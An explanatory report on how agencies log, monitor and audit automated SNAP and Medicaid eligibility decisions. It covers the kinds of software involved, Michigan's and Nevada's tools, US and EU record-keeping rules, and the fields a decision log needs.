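# Logging, monitoring and auditing automated public benefits decisions

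## How automated benefits decisions are made, and what needs recording

Public benefits programs help people pay for food and health care and get through periods without work, and each program has rules about who qualifies. In the United States, state agencies run many of these programs day to day, including the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities. These agencies rely on software called automated eligibility systems to decide, or help staff decide, whether a person qualifies for a benefit and how much they get. Private companies such as Deloitte design and operate many of these systems, according to WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, and errors in Deloitte's systems have caused eligible people to lose their benefits.

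When an agency loads a wrong number into its benefits software, every household in the same position gets the wrong answer until someone notices, whereas a caseworker who misreads a pay stub gets one household's case wrong. Some of the software's wrong answers will be wrongful denials, meaning that eligible people are refused benefits or have them terminated. Appealing one wrongful denial, or finding and correcting all of them, depends on the agency's records, made at the time, of what the system did in each case and what had changed beforehand. Records make an agency accountable only if someone with the power to act reads them, but without them the agency may be unable to work out which rules its system applied to a past case.

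### From application to payment

A parent with two children earns $2,700 a month and applies for food aid. *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (Smith, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 24 leaders from seven states about the systems that handle such applications, and describes the technology behind each step.

The parent starts with an online form, though states also take applications on paper and in person. Many portals prompt applicants to create an account, and some also require them to prove their identity. The parent then uploads pay stubs and other documents. Optical character recognition, software that turns an image of a page into text, can read the figures from these documents. If it reads $2,700 as $2,100, every later step may use the wrong income.

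The next step is data matching, in which the system checks what the parent wrote against outside databases. It uses Equifax's Work Number for jobs and wages, Social Security records, and citizenship records, and it checks for duplicate benefits in other states. A matched record can be out of date or belong to a different person. Even a small discrepancy, such as slightly different incomes on two aid applications, can cause eligible people to be dropped from a program, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*.

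The facts then go to the rules engine, the part of the system that applies eligibility rules written by people, such as income limits. It compares the household's income with the limit for three people and works out the benefit. Smith and colleagues call the result an initial determination, which a caseworker reviews before making the final one. Some states now add a check at this point, using a risk model or a case-reading tool (an AI tool that reads a case file and flags likely errors for staff to check) to mark cases that look wrong. The caseworker weighs the file, the rules engine's result and any flag. Aаcaseworker's decision to depart from the system's recommendation is called an override. Finally, the system sends a notice of the outcome and, if the claim is approved, starts the payment.

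On paper, software advises and a person decides. In practice, the software has decided at any step where the outcome takes effect without staff doing anything. By that test, an identity check that blocks an applicant from submitting the form is a decision, and so is an automatic renewal or termination that no caseworker opens. A flag is harder to classify. It doesn't refuse anyone, but it determines whose case gets a second look, and a hurried caseworker may treat it as the answer. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, warned in Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) that human reviewers will defer to AI systems too much unless they know the systems' limits. A useful record therefore keeps the software's recommendation and the caseworker's action as separate, timestamped entries. The times can show an auditor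 that a caseworker approved a denial eight seconds after the file was opened, which the words "caseworker reviewed" would not.

### Four kinds of software and their errors

A rules engine checks explicit conditions. For example, a three-person household passes the income test if its monthly income is at or below the limit. The same facts and rules give the same result every time, so an error repeats exactly, and an investigator with the right records can reproduce it. Errors often enter when people translate policy into code. Smith and colleagues quote the legal scholar Danielle Citron, who observed in 2008 that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they translate them. They also give a large example from 2023, when states were resuming Medicaid eligibility checks after the pandemic. Systems in 29 states checked renewals for whole households instead of for each person,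 and hundreds of thousands of children, along with adults, wrongly lost coverage.

Bots do clerical work, such as following a script to copy data between programs that are often too old to exchange it directly. This is called robotic process automation. Smith and colleagues list such scripts among the technologies behind eligibility rules, along with spreadsheets and mainframe code in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960. Because a bot makes no judgment about a case, its errors are easy to overlook. If an update moves a field on the screen, the bot may paste the rent into the box for income, or stop halfway through a batch. If it signs in with a staff member's account, the record will show that person making the entry.

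A predictive risk score comes from a statistical model trained on past cases with known outcomes. For each new case, the model estimates the chance of an error, usually without identifying what the error is. Gilman told Michigan Advance that actual fraud is rare, so fraud models have little good data and produce many false alarms and misses. Even a fairly good model can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 cases contain an error, and that a model flags 80 of those but also flags one in ten of the 1,900 correct cases. Staff then receive 270 flags, of which 190, or about 70%, are for correct cases. Scores also become less reliable through drift, which is a change over time in the cases a model processes or in how well it performs on them.

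A language-model case reader reads the text of a case file, such as application answers, pay stubs and caseworker notes, and lists possible discrepancies. It can handle messy documents that no rule was written for. It can also report a figure that appears nowhere in the file, miss one that does, or give different answers on two readings of the same file. Its output may change when staff reword the prompt (the instructions sent to the model with each file) or when the vendor replaces the model, which can happen without the agency changing anything.

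Agencies combine these tools. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan's case reader uses AI alongside rules-based indicators. If a case record contains only "flagged," a reviewer cannot tell whether a fixed rule or a model raised the flag, so they would not know which to investigate.

### The decision log and the change log

A fictional agency decides 2,000 applications each working day and denies 400 of them, or 20%. On 1 October, a routine software update, release 42, loads an old income table that lowers the monthly income limit for a three-person household from $2,900 to $2,500. The agency starts wrongly denying 40 eligible households a day, including the parent with two children who earns $2,700. Daily denials rise to 440, or 22% of applications, an increase that could pass for ordinary variation.

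Two records are relevant to this mistake, the decision log and the change log. The decision log records what the system received, applied, produced and passed on in each case. For the parent with two children, it would hold the income figure and its source, the $2,500 limit and the release number, the denial and its reason, and the notice sent. The change log records every change to a model, rule, threshold, prompt or data source, with its author, approval and dates. Its entry for release 42 would show who built the release, who approved it, when it went live and which income table it replaced.

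The agency needs both logs to identify the affected cases. The decision log records only that the system compared an income of $2,700 with a limit of $2,500 and correctly found the income too high. The change log records that a new table went live on 1 October, but not whom it affected. The release number links the two logs, so the agency can list every three-person household with an income above $2,500 and up to $2,900 that it has denied since that date, and reopen those cases. After ten working days there would be 400 of them.

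Model changes and policy triggers need particular care because they are easy to leave out of the record. A model change is any alteration to a statistical or language model or its settings, including an update made by a vendor. Agency staff may not know about a vendor's update unless the contract requires the vendor to tell them. A policy trigger is an event that changes how the system treats a case or starts action on one, such as a new income limit, a renewal date or a data match. A trigger that concerns a single household, such as a wage match that prompts the system to review its benefits, belongs in that household's decision log. A new income limit applies to everyone, so it belongs in the change log, and the record of each later decision needs to cite the limit that applied.

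The system records each event in real time, but checks on those records follow within minutes if software runs them or within days if staff do, and the audit may come years later. CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*, a report from a think tank that wants Congress to repeal recent SNAP cuts, illustrates the normal delay. The federal government will not finalize its accuracy figures for fiscal year 2026 until 30 June 2027, 21 months after that year began. By then an agency may have overwritten the income table and a vendor may have retired the model, so anything not recorded on the day could be impossible to recover.

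### The payment error rate and the 2025 law

States have a new financial reason to use AI in this process. The payment error rate measures the share of US food aid (SNAP) paid in the wrong amount, counting both overpayments and underpayments. The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, put the national rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, down modestly from the year before (USDA, 2026). Overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points of the total and underpayments 1.33, according to CBPP.

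Until now the federal government has paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act (H.R. 1), which became law on 4 July 2025, makes most states with an error rate of 6% or more pay a share. The bands in the table come from Public Consulting Group's *PCG Summary* (2025). The state counts come from CBPP and use fiscal 2025 rates.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | States in the band |
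|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | 9 |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | 6, including Nevada (6.22%) |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | 16, including Michigan (9.89%) |
| 10% or more | 15% | 13, including Florida (12.97%), plus 6 that qualify for a delay |

The first shares are due in fiscal 2028, which begins on 1 October 2027. For that year, a state can use either its fiscal 2025 or fiscal 2026 error rate. From fiscal 2029, the share is based on the error rate from three years earlier.

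States with very high error rates get more time. According to the Food Research & Action Center (FRAC), an anti-hunger group, a state qualifies if its error rate times 1.5 is at least 20%, which means a rate of about 13.33% or higher. A state that meets the test in fiscal 2025 can wait until fiscal 2029, and one that meets it in fiscal 2026 can wait until fiscal 2030, but no state can use the delay twice (FRAC, 2025).

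All of these dates may change. On 6 December 2026, leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees unveiled a farm bill that would postpone the state share until fiscal 2030, according to *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026). As of 8 December, the bill still needed Congress's approval, according to *New farm bill would give states more time to fix SNAP errors* (Marketplace, 2026).

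CBPP's rough estimates of what states could owe in fiscal 2028 are $50 million for Nevada, $300 million for Michigan and $900 million for Florida. In October 2026, the same law cuts the federal contribution to states' administrative costs from 50% to 25%, so states will have less federal help paying for the caseworkers who might prevent errors. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, found that what states owe will vary considerably from year to year through chance alone.

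The payment error rate also leaves out wrongful denials. Paying an eligible household $100 a month too little counts as an error, but turning the same household away does not. Officials measure wrongful denials separately, but that measure does not affect the cost share. The 40 households that the fictional agency refuses each day would not raise its payment error rate, so staff who use a tool only to lower that rate would have no reason to look for those households with it.

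### Michigan's case-reading tool

Michigan's SNAP payment error rate rose from 9.53% in fiscal 2024 to 9.89% in fiscal 2025. At 10%, the state's share of costs would rise from 10% to 15%. The state is spending $37.5 million to lower the rate. *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026) gives a breakdown, obtained through a records request, that includes $12 million for information technology, $10 million for staff and overtime, and $6 million for the consulting firm McKinsey.

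On 17 March 2026 David Knezek, chief operating officer of the Michigan Department of Health and Human Services, told a state Senate subcommittee that the department had deployed an AI case-reading tool. He said staff could review only a relatively small number of cases by hand. With the tool, the department would be able to "scan every single case in a perfect environment" before money went out, and concentrate on the cases most likely to contain a payment error. Michigan Advance's report of the hearing also quoted him as saying that the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud." Most payment errors are honest mistakes by staff or applicants rather than fraud. The difference matters for the record because a flag labelled "possible fraud" can send a household into an investigation, while one labelled "income does not match pay stub" may lead only to a phone call.

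Knezek told the senators that the tool had completed 17,500 case reads in three months and that about 1,500 of those reads had caught "more than $150,000 worth of potential payment errors," according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*. That is roughly $100 for each of those 1,500 reads. Blake attaches the dollar figure to all 17,500 reviews, which would make it less than $9 each. State officials have not disclosed how often the tool flags a case incorrectly, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the $150,000 was real. The 17,500 reads are also far short of "every single case" in a program that serves about 1.4 million people in the state.

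Department spokesperson Erin Stover told Michigan Advance that eligibility staff remain responsible for all case decisions and use the tools to flag discrepancies. She also said that the department does not use public-facing generative AI to process cases, and that it tells applicants it may verify their information through data matching and review. Her description of that notice did not mention AI. The case reader, called the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), runs on Google's Vertex AI. Many different models can be built and run on that platform, so its name does not identify the model that reads the files.

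On 30 July 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan wrote to the department to request its records under the state's freedom of information law. In the ACLU of Michigan's *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), Philip Mayor and Amir Saeed recalled the state's earlier automated unemployment system, which wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud. They argued that the 2025 law penalizes states for wrongly granting benefits but not for wrongly denying them, and so rewards erring toward denial. They are right about outright denials, but their argument is weaker for households already receiving aid, because underpaying one of them does count as an error.

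Their letter contains 13 requests. Several concern the purchase and approval of the tool: bids, test results, contracts with Google and other companies, and whatever Michigan sent to the federal Food and Nutrition Service, whose guidance requires states to get approval for machine-learning tools before using them. Others concern its performance, including any documents about false or fabricated outputs and any error rates for applicants with limited English or incomplete paperwork. The ACLU also wants to know how staff must handle a flag, and whether they can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. It requested any audit logs since the launch, and counts of how many cases processed by the tool ended in grants, denials or recalculations.

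A department with a sound decision log could produce those counts in an afternoon. However, the ACLU did not explicitly include a history of changes to the model or its prompts in its list. Without that history, even a complete set of error rates would not show whether the tool had changed between March, when Knezek described it, and July.

### Nevada, Florida and other states

Nevada chose a predictive risk score and has spent about $1 million on a product from the analytics company SAS, according to Blake. SAS says the product scores the state's SNAP cases each month so that staff can start with those where an error is most likely and the most money is at risk. It also says caseworkers identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments from the first two months of results, but gives no figure for underpayments. Nevada has said the system has not led to wrongful denials or delays. Outsiders could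 test that claim only with a record of what happened to each case after it was scored.

SAS also says its model will become more precise as it takes in each month's data. If the company retrains Nevada's model monthly, a score of 80 in March may not mean the same as 80 in June. West Virginia has bought the same technology for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully operating by early 2027. Uses elsewhere are more modest. Axios reported that some states are introducing chatbots to answer Medicaid questions, and that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim.

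Florida's plans are the least settled. Its legislature set aside $4 million for a vendor that can use machine learning to review SNAP eligibility decisions, find the root causes of errors and get the error rate below 6%. The state had already cut its rate from just over 15% in fiscal 2024 to 12.97% in fiscal 2025, below the 13.33% that would have earned it a delay. Garcia's *Florida may hire an AI vendor* found only five sentences of instructions for the contract, which left it unclear whether the AI would flag cases for people to review or make decisions itself. Lawmakers also ordered monthly reports on errors and their main causes, starting on 1 August. But they removed the nearly $50 million the state's welfare agency had requested to modernize its aging eligibility system, so any new AI tool may have to work with data from the old system.

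## What the law requires agencies to record, report and keep

States such as Michigan, Nevada and Florida run food aid under federal rules, which specify what a state must tell the federal government before it starts using a new tool. Medicaid has its own record-keeping rules, federal agencies follow a White House memorandum on AI, and the European Union has a general AI law that applies to benefits systems. These rules differ in which systems they cover, what an agency must log or report, how long it must keep the records, and who may see them. None describes the whole record an agency would need to explain a denial and trace its cause.

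Most of the US duties that deal specifically with automation are duties to report. A report gives a regulator totals, such as the number of applications denied in October, while a log preserves the facts of each case so that someone can later work out why a particular household was denied.

### Food aid: notice for bots, approval for AI

On 24 February 2025, the Food and Nutrition Service, the USDA agency that oversees SNAP, sent every state a memo titled *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025). Under the memo, a state only has to notify the service before using bots and similar tools, but it needs approval before using AI or any other advanced automation that the memo does not list. USDA (2026) later announced that the service would become the Food and Nutrition Administration, and the new name took effect on 1 June 2026, according to the agency's website.

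The tools that need only a notice vary widely in their effects. Kentucky has a chatbot that answers general questions. An Illinois bot processes a household's periodic report without staff if nothing has changed. A Texas bot compares the eligibility system with death records. When it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it updates the case, which triggers a notice of adverse action warning that the state is about to cut or end benefits. If the death record is wrong, a living person could lose food aid.

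Tools that use machine learning need approval, as do tools that "use logic to flag case record materials or data" for review beyond the standard process. Michigan's case-reading tool and Nevada's risk score both appear to fit the second description. As a result, a bot that starts a termination can face less federal scrutiny than a tool that sends a file back to a caseworker. This is because a bot follows fixed instructions that a state can test in advance, whereas newer technologies, according to the memo, may introduce bias or errors into eligibility decisions. But the memo's categories only loosely reflect how serious a mistake would be for the household.

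In its request for approval, a state must show how the tool's design and use reduce bias, and explain the expected effects on access to the program, staff duties, security, fairness and privacy. The two requirements that matter most for record-keeping are summaries of how the state will audit individual actions by the tool when someone appeals, and how it will monitor the tool's accuracy and equity over time.

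Suppose the fictional agency's case-reading tool flags a parent's pay stubs and the parent later appeals. To audit that flag, staff would need the documents the tool read, the prompt and model version in use that day, the flag itself and the caseworker's response. A state cannot describe a credible audit procedure without planning to keep these records, but the memo does not list them, set a retention period or require the state to publish its request. If Michigan filed a request for approval of its tool, the papers the ACLU of Michigan has asked for should include both summaries.

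The approval requirement also has a weak legal basis. Each page of the memo carries a notice that guidance documents lack the force of law unless a statute expressly authorizes them or a contract incorporates them. USDA still has leverage, because a separate regulation requires states to get approval for new systems. But a state could cite the notice to object to the memo's AI requirements.

The rules also assume that a public employee is involved in decisions made with software. SNAP law has requirements for merit system personnel, meaning government staff employed under civil service rules, who normally certify that a household is eligible. *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), a Food and Nutrition Service memo of 14 May, invites states to propose demonstration projects in which other workers do the certifying, but it does not mention records. In a state that takes up the offer, "worker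 approved" in a decision log could refer to a civil servant or to a contractor's employee. An auditor would need to know which, especially if the contractor also supplied the software.

### The major-change rule

The duty to notify comes from a regulation, 7 CFR 272.15, whose text as of July 2026 is in eCFR's *Major changes in program design*. A state must tell the federal service about a major change but does not need its approval to go ahead. The state must give notice once its leaders approve the plan, and at least 120 days before it starts the change or signs a contract for it. If it cannot give that much notice, it must report the change as soon as it can and explain why.

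The regulation refers to "automated systems" rather than AI, so it covers rules engines. Major changes include replacing the software used to certify households, adding functions to it, or putting an online application in front of it. Changes to automation are exempt if the state documents that they will affect fewer than 5% of applicants or participants.

In its first report, the state must describe how it will test the change, monitor the effects, and respond if the change causes problems. It must also forecast how the change will affect the payment error rate, processing times, and the negative error rate, which measures wrongful denials and terminations. The forecast of the negative error rate is useful because the federal cost share gives states no reason to make one.

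After that, the state sends monthly figures every quarter. The figures start with the quarter before the change, as a baseline, and continue until one year after the change is fully in place. They cover applications received, approved on time, approved late and denied, with similar counts for renewals. The state must separate denials for ineligibility from denials made because the agency could not determine eligibility. It must also report separately on households with elderly or disabled members.

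This rule would probably not cover release 42. Loading an income table is routine maintenance and adds no function to the system. Even if someone had foreseen the mistake, its effect would have been below the 5% threshold, because the 40 households wrongly denied each day are 2% of the agency's 2,000 daily applications.

If release 42 had also included a major new feature, though, the agency would have had to report. In a month with 21 working days, its denials would have risen from 8,400 to 9,240. The federal service would have seen October's figure only after the quarter ended in December, and by then the agency would have wrongly denied about 2,500 households. The standard figures also aren't broken down by household size or income, so an official could have seen that denials for ineligibility had risen, but not that three-person households accounted for the whole increase.

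If the figures indicate harm, the service must work with the state to correct the cause and can require a formal corrective action plan. A state can lose federal money for administration if it fails to report, but this rule sets no automatic penalty for a state that reports properly and still harms applicants.

USDA expects more of these reports. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published on 7 January, revised the paperwork estimate without changing the rule. It raised the estimated number of states reporting each year from 13 to 20 and the total burden from 8,860 hours to 13,520, partly because states were using bots more. The service expected 40 notifications a year, 33 of which would qualify as major changes. It counted no hours for record-keeping, so the estimate covers compiling totals but not preserving the cases behind them.

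The service then raised its estimate after consulting officials in Kentucky, Tennessee and Ohio, according to Robinson's *Supporting Statement*, USDA's justification for the request. The time for a notification rose from 60 hours to 70, and the time for a standard quarterly report from 70 to 75. The new total was 14,620 hours, at a cost of about $1.07 million a year before federal reimbursement. The notice had drawn one relevant public comment, which suggested simpler forms or automated collection. USDA sent the revised figures to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that approves federal paperwork, on 21 May 2026 and invited comments until 22 June, according to its *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2026).

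The major-change rule sets no retention period. SNAP's general rule, 7 CFR 272.1(f), requires states to keep program records for at least three years from the month each record originated. That works well enough for a denial but less well for a change log, because a change can affect decisions for more than three years. For example, an agency that sets a threshold in January 2024 and still uses it in 2028 could discard the log entry explaining it as early as 2027.

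Before a hearing, households have a right under 7 CFR 273.15 to examine their case file and the documents the state will rely on. The major-change rule gives them no right to see what a state reports. Neither of these general rules mentions software versions, so a parent denied under release 42 could see the income figure and the $2,500 limit but might not be able to find out when that limit entered the system.

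### Medicaid: a record for every case

Medicaid's recordkeeping rules apply regardless of the technology an agency uses, even if its software is too simple to count as AI. Under 42 CFR 431.17, a state must keep a record for each applicant and beneficiary that includes the application, the date and basis of each decision, the evidence for it and the notices sent. The evidence includes information from outside databases, so a wage match that led to a denial belongs in the record. A companion rule, 42 CFR 435.914, requires the agency to put this material in the person's case record.

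The state must keep the record while the case is active and for at least three years afterwards. It must store these records electronically and make them available to federal and state auditors, generally within 30 days of a request. A separate rule, 42 CFR 431.242, lets applicants examine their case files before a hearing.

These come closest of the US rules to requiring a decision log, but they do not require a change log. They cover the facts about the person and the agency's reasons, but do not expressly include the version of the income table, who approved it or what it replaced. An auditor in 2035 could have every pay stub from 2020 and still be unable to rerun the case under the rules in force at the time.

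An error that affects many cases can also be hard to detect from individual case records. In 2023, systems in 29 states wrongly checked Medicaid renewals by household instead of by person. A child's file might have shown a termination and a plausible reason for it, so finding the common cause required comparing many files or examining the software.

### Federal agencies and the April 2026 deadline

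Federal agencies have a more explicit duty to monitor AI after they deploy it. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum also known as M-25-21, set minimum practices for high-impact AI. Russell Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget on 3 April 2025. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Under the memorandum, AI is presumed to be high-impact if it is used to decide applications for critical federal benefits, check continued eligibility, detect fraud or impose penalties.

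Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team must review. Once the system is running, the agency must keep testing it and have people review it periodically. This monitoring must be able to detect "changes to an AI system after deployment," as well as changes in the data or in how staff use the system. That wording would cover a vendor's unannounced model update, which the SNAP major-change rule might not cover. The agency must also document the system and, "where possible," develop ways to trace what happened.

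The memorandum does not specify what a log entry should contain or how long agencies must keep it. It requires agencies to give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate," but it grants no right to see a log. Most agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, along with summaries of any waivers. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice if following it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Small pilot programs are exempt from the minimum practices if they meet certain conditions.

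These requirements apply only to federal agencies. A state agency that decides SNAP or Medicaid applications does not have to follow them, even though the federal government pays for much of those programs. The memorandum therefore does not cover Michigan's case-reading tool, although a federal agency using the same tool to help decide benefits might well have to monitor it.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices or stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that monitoring protocols were unfinished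 and no independent review had taken place. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, including a records management system at the Environmental Protection Agency and two AI assistants at the Department of Energy. Those decisions may have been correct, since an AI assistant that drafts emails is not obviously a principal basis for decisions about anyone's benefits. But each agency makes the initial classification itself, and the high-impact label would give it extra work. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees Medicaid, was among several departments that had not posted an updated inventory.

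The episode is modest evidence that public records are useful. Because NASA had posted an updated inventory, FedScoop's reporters could see that its practice differed from its emailed statement. They had much less to check at the departments that had not posted one.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act goes further and requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs themselves. A system is high-risk under point 5(a) of Annex III if a public authority, or someone acting for one, uses it to evaluate whether people qualify for essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The deployer is usually the benefits agency, and an agency that builds its own system can be both.

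Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system is working. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the article lists items to record, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for benefits systems. A vendor could produce a log that helps its engineers find faults but leaves out the income limit applied to a particular household. The article therefore leaves the contents of a decision log mostly to technical standards and the agency's contract.

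Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Each party has to keep only the logs under its control, so an agency whose vendor hosts the system could hold very few of them.

Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a benefits dispute. If release 42 had been part of an AI system, the logs from 1 October could have been deleted the following April, before many households knew they had grounds to complain. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, so an auditor in the third year might be able to read how the system was designed but find no record of what it did in a particular case.

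Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, an agency that uses a high-risk system must monitor it, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and tell applicants when it makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 27 requires a public agency to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must cover who might be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain, and the agency must notify the national supervisory authority of the results. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyze performance data for as long as the system is in use. To do this, the provider may need the agency to share what happened after each recommendation, such as whether a caseworker overrode it or an appeal judge reversed the decision.

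Applicants have a narrower right than national authorities, which can demand documentation and logs. Under Article 86, a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output is entitled to a clear explanation from the agency of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to the log. Without a good log, however, the agency might have trouble explaining the decision accurately, particularly if the vendor has since replaced the model.

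The 2026 amendments to the Act allow agencies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The safeguards include deleting the data once the bias has been corrected, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. An agency that wanted to prove later that the correction had worked would need to keep its test results in another form.

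Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation published on 24 July, postponed them. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. According to Cuatrecasas, the European Commission had proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards, but the European Parliament and the Council insisted on a fixed date, 2 December 2027. Articles 72 and 86 are in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but they depend on a system being classed as high-risk, and the classification rules were postponed too.

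Systems that public authorities already use can have longer to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities. Under Article 111, however, a system on the market before 2 December 2027 must comply earlier if its design changes significantly after that date.

An agency that wants to rely on the later deadline therefore needs a good change log, since without one it would struggle to show that the design had stayed the same. It is also unclear how much change would count as a redesign. Correcting an income limit probably would not, but replacing the underlying language model might well. Retraining a risk score every month could fall somewhere in between.

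### How the laws compare

| Law | Systems covered | What to log or report | How long to keep it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP major-change rule | Major changes to automated systems, including rules engines | Advance notice, then quarterly totals | No period in this rule; three years under SNAP's general rule | USDA |
| SNAP automation memo | AI and other automation the memo does not list | Plans for auditing individual actions and monitoring accuracy and equity | No period | USDA |
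| Medicaid record rules | Every eligibility decision, however made | Facts, evidence, reasons and notices in each case | While the case is active, plus three years | Auditors; applicants before a hearing |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact AI at federal agencies | Impact assessments, monitoring and an annual inventory | No period | OMB; the public sees inventories and waiver summaries |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI, including AI that assesses eligibility for benefits | Automatic event logs, a rights assessment and performance monitoring | Logs for at least six months; technical documentation for ten years | Authorities; affected people can get an explanation |

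### Why rules engines can fall outside the AI laws

The duties in the last two rows of the table would not apply to Release 42 even if a federal or European agency had installed it, because an old income table in a rules engine is not normally AI in the legal sense. M-25-21 excludes robotic process automation and "other systems whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules." The EU Act defines AI by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and its introductory text excludes systems that carry out operations under rules written solely by people.

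M-25-21 can cover one tool but not another that does the same thing. Suppose two federal agencies flag every household whose reported rent is higher than its income. One agency's staff wrote that rule by hand, while the other agency trained a small statistical model that arrived at the same rule from past cases. Both tools flag the same households and make the same mistakes. M-25-21 covers the trained model, since it specifies that no system is too simple to count as AI, but it does not cover the handwritten rule.

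There are reasonable arguments for leaving rules engines out of the definition. Staff can read a written rule and test it before use, and it always gives the same answer for the same facts. A definition broad enough to include every rule would also cover spreadsheets and benefit calculators, which could leave a small agency with more assessments than it can handle. Other laws, including the Medicaid record rules, already apply to decisions made with rules engines.

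These arguments justify testing a rules engine less than a language model, but an agency still has good reason to keep a history of the engine's changes, because staff can inspect an old rule only if the agency kept it. A rules engine treats every household in the same position the same way, which makes it easy to test but also means that an error like release 42's affects all of them. The 2023 Medicaid renewal failures showed that such an error can do widespread harm without any machine learning.

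Systems that combine AI with fixed rules are harder to classify. M-25-21 applies only to the functions that use or rely on AI, not to the whole system around them. Blake reported that Michigan's tool combines AI with rules-based indicators. A federal agency running a similar tool would have to monitor the AI, but it might have no equivalent duty for a fixed indicator that wrongly flagged people. In the EU, some elaborate rule-based systems may count as AI, because the AI Act's introductory text includes logic-based methods that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. An agency and its vendor could disagree about whether a system counts as AI, and the vendor may have a financial interest in the answer.

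Some policies avoid the problem by focusing on a system's effect on people. HHS (2024) published a plan for states that use automation in the benefits programs it funds. The plan was mainly about AI, but HHS strongly encouraged states to apply the same principles to other automated systems and to check those systems for bias and risks to people's rights. The recommendations were not mandatory, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the plan.

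The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also applies whether or not the software counts as AI. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect people, and it entitles those people to meaningful information about the logic involved. Under European regulators' guidance, a decision still counts as solely automated if the human step is only a token one, so an agency that says a caseworker reviewed each denial may need the decision log's timestamps to prove it.

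## Recording each decision

The law lets the agency decide most of what goes in a decision log, so the agency needs its own standard for whether the log is good enough. One test is whether someone unfamiliar with a case could tell from its record what data the system had, which rule and model version it applied, what output it produced, what a person did with that output, and what the claimant was told.

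The test is whether a stranger could understand the record, because the people who remember the case will often be gone by the time an appeal judge or auditor reads it. An entry such as "R17, auto, OK" may be clear to the programmer who designed it, but an auditor could not interpret it unless the agency had also kept a list of what its codes meant when the entry was made.

### The fields of a decision log

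Every entry needs a case number and a unique event number. The case number lets an auditor find every event for one household, and the event number lets them match a denial to its notice. Without event numbers, a household that applied in September and again in October could have two denials and two notices, with no reliable way to pair them. Each person in the household needs an identifier too. Without one, a log could not have shown whether the systems behind the 2023 Medicaid failures had assessed a child separately. The entry should also identify the component or person that produced it, so that an auditor can tell a bot's work from a caseworker's.

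Timestamps establish the order of events, and a small inconsistency can make a decision appear to come after a system change when it came before, or vice versa. If an agency's offices are four hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), a vendor's UTC clock will record a decision made there at 9 p.m. on 30 September as 1 a.m. on 1 October. If release 42 took effect on 1 October, an auditor searching the vendor's log for decisions made under that release would wrongly include this one. Recording the time zone prevents this. It also helps to record when an event happened separately from when the system logged it, because a bot that runs overnight may log a whole day's cases at once.

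For each input, the log should record the value, its source, the period it describes and the date the system obtained it. A wage of $2,700 from a September pay stub is better evidence of current income than the same figure from a database last updated in March. If two sources disagree, the log should include both figures and show which one the system used. It should store copies of the values rather than links to outside databases, because the linked records may have changed by the time an auditor checks them. It should also keep scanned documents, so that an auditor can see whether the software misread a figure.

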